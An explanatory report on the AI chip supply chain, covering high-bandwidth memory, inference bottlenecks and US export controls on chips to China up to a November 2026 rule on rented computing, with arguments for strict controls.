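# Export Controls and the AI Chip Supply Chain: How Custom Chips, High-Bandwidth Memory and Foundry Capacity Shape Who Can Train and Serve Frontier Models

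## How an AI chip is built and why memory limits it

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence models. Data centres use thousands of these chips together to train a model and then to run it for users. Only a few firms can make them. American companies such as Nvidia and Google design the leading chips, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the processors, and three companies make nearly all of the specialised memory that sits beside them: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Since 2022 the United States has used this concentration to limit China's computing power through export controls, which require companies to obtain a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. The concentration also affects large technology companies in the United States, which compete for the output of the same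 factories.

Export controls cover several parts of the supply chain, including finished chips, the memory inside them and the machines that make both. The effect that restricting one part can have depends on how the parts fit together.

### From design to data centre

Production starts with a designer, which plans the circuits but usually owns no factory. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the leading American designers, and Broadcom helps large customers develop their own chips. Nvidia (2026) says in its *2026 Annual Report* that it aims to complete a new data-centre design every year. Work on successive generations overlaps, so a single design can take longer than a year.

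The designer sends the finished plan to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. TSMC is the foundry for the leading AI chips. The foundry builds the circuits for many copies of the design, layer by layer, on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The die that does an AI chip's calculations is called the logic die. According to the trade publication EMSNow, a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average to pass through a factory and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes. When a process is new, the factory needs around 24 weeks more to raise its yield, the share of units that work.

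Meanwhile, a memory company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built from stacked memory dies. This takes longer than making the logic. Going from bare wafer to finished stack takes more than two quarters, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*.

Advanced packaging then joins the logic die to the HBM stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes CoWoS, the TSMC method that today's leading chips use. The logic die and the stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries short, dense wiring between them. An ordinary circuit board cannot replace the interposer because each HBM3E stack has more than a thousand wires to the processor, too many for a board to carry (Patel, Xie and Bennett, *Scaling the Memory Wall*, 2025). The stacks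 must also sit directly against the edge of the logic die, and two of its four edges have to stay free for other connections, which limits how much memory a designer can add.

Nvidia names the contract manufacturers Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble and test its final products, which reach data centres as boards and complete servers. The trade association ECIA allows four to eight weeks for the final assembly and test of a semiconductor. Added to the half-year or more for memory, that suggests roughly seven or eight months from the first memory wafer to a packaged AI chip, excluding server assembly. This is only a rough estimate because ECIA's range covers chips in general, and CoWoS is harder than most packaging. Queues also lengthen the process, and Nvidia reports that it has faced lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies. The scarcest parts have changed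 from year to year, as a later section explains.

### How high-bandwidth memory works

HBM is made of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. In an ordinary server, the DRAM sits on separate modules, and data reach the processor across the circuit board through a fairly narrow channel. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) recounts that AMD began work on a wider channel in the mid-2000s and that its partner SK Hynix produced the first HBM chip in December 2013. The two companies stacked the DRAM dies and moved the stack next to the processor, where there is room for many more wires.

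The speed of HBM comes mostly from the number of those wires. The bandwidth of a stack, meaning the amount of data it can deliver each second, is the number of data connections times the rate of each one, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. A stack of HBM3 has 1,024 connections, each of which carries up to 6.4 gigabits a second:

1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 819 gigabytes (GB) per second

A module of DDR4, an older type of standard memory, transfers about 25.6 GB per second, according to TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025). Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that has become the usual unit of comparison, has five HBM3 stacks that run somewhat below their maximum speed and together transfer 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second.

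Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give these figures for the successive generations:

| Generation | Year | Data connections | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most dies per stack | Largest stack (GB) | Nvidia chip, with its number of stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 128 | 4 | 4 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 | 8 | 8 | V100 (4) |
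| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 | 12 | 24 | A100 (5) |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 | 12 | 24 | H100 (5) |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 | B100 (8) |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 | R100 (8) |

Individual products can be faster. Micron (2025), in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, put the speed of its HBM4 at over 11 gigabits per second per connection, which works out to about 2.8 TB per second per stack.

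### Why it is hard to make

An HBM die starts out much like any other DRAM die. Hsu (2025), in slides for TrendForce, describes the steps that follow. The factory etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power between the layers of the stack. The factory adds metal wiring and a grid of tiny solder bumps on the front, then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down the back. It forms a second set of bumps there, removes the carrier, stacks the dies and seals them in a protective compound. By then each die is only 30 to 50 micrometres thick. The top die needs no vias because nothing sits above it.

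The makers differ in how they bond the layers. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies and press each new layer into place with heat. SK Hynix melts the solder of the whole stack at once, then fills the gaps with a liquid compound. This is faster, and TrendForce says the compound conducts heat about twice as well as the film, which matters because DRAM is sensitive to heat. But pressing holds the thin dies flat, and without it SK Hynix had to find other ways to stop them from warping.

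The base die sits at the bottom of the stack and contains no main memory. It holds the interface to the processor, a central field of vias that feeds the layers above, and test circuits (*DL-PIM*, 2025). Memory companies used to make this die with their own DRAM processes, but HBM4 has twice as many connections as the previous generation, and some makers now want the finer circuits of a foundry. SK Hynix works with TSMC on its HBM4 base die. Micron makes its own for HBM4 but has turned to TSMC for the next version, HBM4E, so TSMC, the dominant maker of logic dies, is gaining a place in memory as well. A base die made on a logic process could also take over some of the processor's work. In *Beyond Host-Side Control*, Yogananda and Li (2026) simulated several ways of dividing the memory controller between the processor and the base die, and found that routine DRAM maintenance could move to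 the base die without reducing bandwidth.

Each layer added to a memory stack is another chance of failure. If 99% of bonds succeed, about 92% of eight-layer stacks (0.99⁸) and 89% of twelve-layer stacks (0.99¹²) remain intact. Patel and colleagues, who use this example, give 87% for twelve layers. They warn that the real decline is steeper because small tilts that are harmless in one layer add up. They think the larger losses come earlier, in making the DRAM dies, because the vias must deliver enough power to the top of the stack.

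The vias also take up room. According to TrendForce's 2024 figures, as reported by I-Connect007, an HBM die is 35 to 45% larger than a die of the same capacity in DDR5, the current standard memory, and its yield is 20 to 30% lower. As a result, HBM uses roughly twice as much wafer as the same amount of DDR5. Micron put the ratio higher, at three, in December 2025 and said it would rise with each generation. Six months later the company gave a ratio of more than three, according to S&P Global (2026). Every wafer used for HBM therefore takes a good deal of ordinary memory off the market.

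### Training, prefill and decode

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the chip multiplies with the incoming data. Training sets those numbers. The chip passes a large batch of text through the model, measures the error, and works backwards to adjust each weight. It applies every weight it fetches from memory to many tokens at once, so arithmetic limits training more often than memory does.

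Inference, or serving, means running the finished model, and it has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt in parallel, much as in training, because they are available from the start. It also stores intermediate results for each token, called "keys" and "values", in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each new token, it must read the weights and the cache again. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode as limited by memory bandwidth.

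Training and inference have become less distinct because reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, also involves decoding. The model decodes to generate many attempts at a task, then learns from their scores.

### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. The weights fill 70 GB, and the chip must read all of them for every token. An H100 can read 3,350 GB per second:

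3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

Each token needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion operations for a model with 70 billion parameters. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on one-byte numbers, enough for about 14,000 tokens per second. With a single user, memory supplies the parameters too slowly to reach that rate, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

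Patel and Singh present the general rule, known as the roofline model. A chip's attainable speed is either its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs on each byte it reads, whichever is lower. Keeping an H100's arithmetic units busy takes nearly 600 operations per byte, while decoding for one user performs two.

Serving many users together closes much of this gap. If a hundred people are waiting for their next token, the chip can read each weight once and use it a hundred times, so the same reading time yields a hundred tokens instead of one. If the chip had to read only the weights, arithmetic would become the limit at around 300 users.

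But each user also has a separate KV cache, and no one else can share the reading of it. Its size in bytes, with two bytes per stored number, is

2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × 2

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are the parallel parts of the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. For Llama 2 70B, an openly available model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, the cache is 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it is 42.9 GB.

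An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which after loading the weights leaves room for seven short conversations but not even one long one. Operators therefore spread a model over several chips. Eight H100s hold 640 GB, which leaves 570 GB for caches, enough for about 425 users with short conversations or 13 with long ones. Reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds in either case, so each user gets roughly 42 tokens per second. But total output falls from nearly 18,000 tokens per second with short conversations to about 550 with long ones, around a thirtieth as much from the same hardware.

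The example leaves out communication between chips and assumes that every token uses every weight. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Fewer weights then have to be read from memory to serve a single user, but a large group of users will together use most of the experts, and all of the experts must stay in memory.

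### What measurements show

Actual speeds can fall well below the calculated ceiling. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decoding of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips. In the main test, with a context of 2,048 tokens, the H100 took 14.8 milliseconds per token, although its bandwidth should have allowed roughly 4 milliseconds, so it reached 27% of its peak bandwidth. The L4, a much cheaper chip with less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, reached about 81% of its own peak.

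Chen's explanation is launch overhead, the time the host computer takes to start each of the many small operations needed to generate a token. This time is about the same for any chip. A slow chip is still reading memory while the host starts the next operation, so the overhead adds little delay, but a fast chip finishes reading sooner and has to wait. Chen tested this with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of operations and replays it in one go. The H100 became 1.26 times faster and the L4 only 1.03 times, as the explanation predicts. But the change saved about 3 of the roughly 10 milliseconds that needed explaining, and the H100 still ran far below its ceiling, so launch overhead is evidently only one of the causes.

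The tests used small models on PyTorch, a general-purpose software library, with its default settings. A 70-billion-parameter model on a commercial serving system should come closer to its ceiling, because it moves more data in each operation and these systems already use CUDA Graphs. The tests do show that batching helps. With four users instead of one, each step on the H100 took 1.25 times as long, and total output rose to 3.2 times its single-user level.

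Longer contexts slowed the chip, as expected, but by more than the time needed to read the larger caches. With four users, the time per step rose from 15 milliseconds at 2,048 tokens to 55 milliseconds at 16,384. At the longer length, the four caches total less than 4 GB, which an H100 could in principle read in little more than a millisecond. Most of the slowdown must have come from how the software handled the cache.

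### Ma and Patterson's case against current chips

Ma and Patterson, both engineers at Google DeepMind, argue that the industry has been building the wrong kind of chip for decoding. GPUs (the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia sells) and Google's TPUs have been designed mainly for training, and the inference versions were usually smaller copies of the training systems. When they wrote, Ma and Patterson knew of no GPU or TPU intended solely for language-model inference. The typical AI chip has a logic die as large as the manufacturing equipment can print, very fast arithmetic, several HBM stacks, and network links that move large blocks of data efficiently. Ma and Patterson call this design "a mismatch" to decoding, which needs little arithmetic and a great deal of memory. Decoding also sends many small messages between chips, so low delay matters more than high network bandwidth.

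The mismatch between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is expected to get worse. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Language models use lower-precision arithmetic, whose speed has grown even faster, so the gap for AI is probably wider than these figures suggest. The price of high-bandwidth memory per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while that of standard DDR4 memory fell by nearly half between 2022 and 2025. Models have also come to need more memory, because those that reason at length generate many tokens before they answer, and users supply longer documents.

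The chip companies Cerebras and Groq tried to do without HBM by keeping the whole model in SRAM, the very fast memory on the logic die itself, but language models outgrew the space and both had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson prefer changes to the memory system. They propose stacking flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, the way HBM stacks DRAM, which they estimate would hold about ten times as much as HBM at similar bandwidth. Flash responds slowly and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit the model's fixed weights but not the constantly changing cache. They also propose placing simple processors next to the memory or beneath it, and redesigning the links between chips to shorten delays.

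They argue from trends and did not test a chip built on these lines, and they acknowledge that software already recovers part of the loss. Operators can batch users, and they can run prefill and decode on separate servers with different hardware for each. Chen also found that much of the H100's existing bandwidth went unused, though this problem was smallest under the heaviest load. With four users, CUDA Graphs sped up the H100 by only 1.11 times, which means that launch overhead shrinks as batches grow. Large providers serve large batches, so memory is still the more likely limit for them, and a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how well it will serve a model. A chip with half the H100's arithmetic speed and the same memory would decode for a single user at almost the same speed, but it would take up to twice as long to train a model.

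## What the United States restricts, from 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It restricted finished AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, added high-bandwidth memory sold on its own in December 2024, and in November 2026 turned to the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. BIS has both tightened and loosened the limit on what China may buy. Its rules kept chips as fast as the H100 from Chinese buyers in 2023 but made them eligible for licences in 2026.

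### The legal tools

How BIS reviews licence applications matters as much as the licence requirement itself. It refuses almost every application under a presumption of denial, but may approve applications under case-by-case review. Most of the rules below apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the places under a US arms embargo. The group includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China (which here includes Hong Kong) is the only member with a large AI industry.

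Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. BIS added 140 names in December 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The companies affected by that month's changes include affiliates of SMIC, China's largest foundry, and the memory companies SwaySure and Fujian Jinhua, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A listed company may still be able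 to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to cover such affiliates, then suspended it in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, according to Policy Risk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026).

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to a foreign-made item if certain American technology or software went directly into making it, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment depends on that technology. Without the rule, the controls would reach few AI chips, because TSMC makes the logic dies in Taiwan and most HBM comes from South Korea. The leading chip and memory factories all use American equipment, so the United States can forbid a sale from Taiwan or South Korea to China.

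When BIS extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and other close partners, which it expected to run similar controls. South Korea and Taiwan did not get that exemption.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a tariff proclamation that uses the same measure, gives the formula:

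TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the product's datasheet. Datasheets often also give a higher speed that relies on skipping zeros, which does not count. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same.

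| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 96 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | 256 |

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it passed both 4,800 on this scale and 600 GB per second on its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, Chinese-market versions of its leading chips with slower links but nearly the same speed at AI arithmetic.

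A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, BIS dropped the link-speed test and adopted performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could sell many small chips, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to connect.

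Under the 2023 thresholds, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Exporters must notify BIS before selling some less powerful chips to China, and BIS can then require a licence. This applies to chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries.

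### Why the H20 was still good at inference

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with these limits (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Its TPP is 2,368, just under the threshold of 2,400. It uses the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. But the 2023 rule set no limit on a chip's memory, and the H20 has more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100.

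For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, an H20 could decode up to 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 48 on an H100. The H20 can do this with about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed because decoding for one user leaves most of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle.

The H20 does less well against the H100 when serving many users at once. If the chips had to read only the weights, arithmetic would become the H20's limit at around 37 users, compared with about 300 for the H100. But they must also read the users' KV caches, which narrows the H100's advantage. Eight H20s have room for about 520 short conversations, compared with 425 on eight H100s, and arithmetic would limit the H20s to a little under 17,000 tokens per second, compared with nearly 18,000 for the H100s. With conversations of 128,000 tokens, the H20s are faster, at roughly 670 tokens per second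 compared with 550. These speeds are upper limits for both chips.

The H20 is much weaker at prefill and at ordinary training, where it would take nearly seven times as long as an H100. The 2023 thresholds therefore slowed training in China far more than serving, although they still allowed chips suited to the decoding part of reinforcement learning.

### Memory and chipmaking equipment

Until December 2024, a Chinese company that designed its own AI chips could buy the HBM for them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted those sales. The rule covers HBM with a bandwidth density (a stack's bandwidth divided by its area) above 2 GB per second per square millimetre. Every kind of HBM in production at the time exceeded that limit. An HBM3 stack, for example, delivers 819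 GB per second from roughly 120 square millimetres, a density of about 7. An exception allows some sales of stacks with a density below 3.3, under certain conditions.

This control applies to HBM sold separately. Once the HBM is part of a finished processor, the limits for AI chips apply instead. Each H20 sold to China could therefore still contain 96 GB of HBM, even though Chinese designers could no longer buy the same memory for their own processors.

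The equipment controls are meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips and memory. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that make logic chips with advanced transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or DRAM at 18 nanometres and below. American citizens need permission to help these factories, even when the goods involved are foreign. The October 2023 changes added more types of equipment, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq.

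In December 2024 BIS added two foreign direct product rules (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, 2024). One covers foreign-made equipment bound for China, and the other covers goods for certain companies on the Entity List. The rules took effect on 2 December, but companies had until the end of the month to comply with most of them, according to Covington.

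### The worldwide licensing rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a top tier of eighteen close partners, caps on the number of chips that many other countries would have been able to receive, and an approved status for data-centre operators that met security conditions. The rule also controlled the weights of advanced AI models, to stop companies from avoiding the chip limits by exporting finished models.

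Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The older controls on China stayed in force. BIS also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" US rules, because their makers may have used American technology without permission.

A less prominent rule from the same month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), stayed in force. It targets Chinese designers that order chips from a foreign foundry under another company's name. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can rebut that presumption, for example by showing that BIS has approved the designer.

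### The H20 reversals of 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 by requiring a licence for it. The ban addressed the gap in the 2023 thresholds but lasted only three months. In July US officials assured Nvidia that they would grant the licences, and AMD received similar assurances for its MI308.

The decision was part of a trade negotiation. Hawkins reported that Washington had also lifted controls on chip-design software in exchange for Chinese exports of rare-earth minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had denied that the H20 was part of such a bargain, but after the reversal he called the restriction "a negotiating chip". In August several news organisations reported that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and AMD reportedly sharing 15% of their China GPU revenue*. By then Nvidia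 had not shipped an H20 to China for months, and Chinese state media were calling the chip unsafe and outdated.

### The January 2026 rule

After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 is well under both limits, and the MI325X is less than 1% under the TPP limit. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is over both. Unlike the 2023 thresholds, the new ones include memory bandwidth, but the limit is well above the bandwidth of the H20 and the H100.

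The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the applicant has to certify several things:

- Exports will not delay any order from an American customer for the applicant's advanced chips, and will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Sales of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States.
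- The chips are not for military use, and the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

To set the cap, BIS compares total shipments in the introduction to the rule but total TPP in the regulation itself, counted from the product's first commercial sale in America to the date of the application. For a single chip model, the two comparisons give the same result. Because the count starts at launch, a chip that sold in large numbers in America in earlier years has a high cap even if it sells little there now. The supply certification names foundry capacity but not HBM or packaging, which could also run short. A later section examines whether sales to China reduce American supply.

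The new policy covers only chips that go from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a Chinese company wants the same H200s for a data centre in another country, or if the chips would be shipped to China directly from abroad. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States first to qualify.

That detour also lets the government collect its 25%. The payment comes from the White House proclamation of 14 January, not the export rule. The proclamation put a 25% duty on imports of certain chips, which it defines by narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth rather than by name. The H200 and the MI325X fall within those ranges. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the duty falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. The proclamation rules out the refund that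 importers can often claim when they re-export goods. A duty on imports also avoids the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports, which was a problem for the earlier plan to take a share of H20 revenue.

### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of the licence applications. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies.

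Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, gives the exact total as 879,868 chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia had approval to sell 75,000 H200s to Alibaba, 75,000 chips to Tencent and a similar number to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. AMD had approvals of about the same size for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The ride-hailing company Didi could buy 24,780 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would match about 880,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and 1.26 million in memory bandwidth.

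Far fewer chips seem to have reached their buyers. The released records list these orders as "not shipped". Nvidia did later sell China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without explaining why that the company had stopped shipping them and left them out of its forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

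The Chinese government may be the larger obstacle. It has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. Most of the chips in Hong Kong cannot be part of the $2.4 billion in sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. The amount of computing power that Washington approved for sale to China is therefore a poor guide to how much China received.

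### The November 2026 rule on computing power abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them abroad. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)).

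The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its response on 15 November and filed the text for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it (BIS, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This arrangement is unusual, and WilmerHale reads it as a sign of disagreement within the government.

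The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted country. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s or H200s

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work across several of them. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a modest service, since the 758 H100s in the earlier example could serve a 70-billion-parameter model to about 40,000 people in short conversations. The threshold counts only arithmetic, so an H200 uses no more of the allowance than an H100, although its memory bandwidth is 43% higher.

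Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to say, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The data centre itself needs a licence if it starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

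BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Exports of these chips to about 40 other countries already required a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but BIS's summary names only the five countries.

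American companies do not need a licence for chips they send to their own data centres in these five countries, as long as they meet the reporting requirements. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as monthly. The exemption does not cover the control on rented computing. An American cloud company can install H200s in Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount of computing to a Chinese firm.

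The rule also narrows the ways a foundry can show that an advanced chip is not restricted, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide, which keeps an important part of the old rule in place.

BIS's legal authority over rented computing is open to dispute. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such rentals. It now maintains that large-scale renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, when it first required licences for chips destined "for an entity" based in China. Morrison Foerster calls claims of this kind contestable. If BIS is right, data centres that followed its earlier advice could face penalties for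 past business as well as having to change future contracts.

The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may revise it afterwards. As of 5 December 2026, BIS had published instructions for the American companies' reports and answers to common questions, and its website showed no amendment to the rule.

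## The case for denying China chips, memory and chipmaking tools

Supporters of strict controls want the United States to keep the largest possible lead over China in computing power. This became official policy in September 2022, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough. Leading advocates include Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations; the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank; and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China.

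Supporters of export controls argue that refusing to sell China chips, memory and chipmaking tools preserves an American lead in AI. They reason that computing power strongly affects how capable a country's AI is, that AI capability matters for military and economic strength, and that China cannot soon make these products itself.

### Computing power and AI capability

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the American edge in AI "rests on one foundation: access to advanced computing power". He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation. Since 2018, the computing power needed to train a frontier model (one at or near the top capability of its time) has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so a country whose chip supply grows more slowly falls behind.

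Chinese companies say they are short of chips. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI developers, has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint. *AI and the American Dream*, Senate committee testimony by Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, cites similar statements from Alibaba and Tencent. It also points to the smuggling of chips into China, which is stronger evidence than the companies' statements because the buyers pay for the chips and take legal risks to get them.

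Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) counters that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Feith's own testimony describes one way around a shortage: distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. He says Chinese labs do this at scale and treats it as a separate gap that needs its own law. But if distillation works well, the quality of China's models depends less on chips than the argument requires. McGuire's version of the premise is easier to defend because it covers running models as well as developing them. A distilled model still needs chips to run, so a shortage would limit how many people China could serve even if its models were nearly as good as American ones.

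### Military and economic value

Moolenaar calls advanced AI chips "foundational to economic growth and military power" (House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026)). Brian Mast, the congressman who released the licence records, says that AI helps to improve other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). If he is right, even a short lead is valuable because it will grow.

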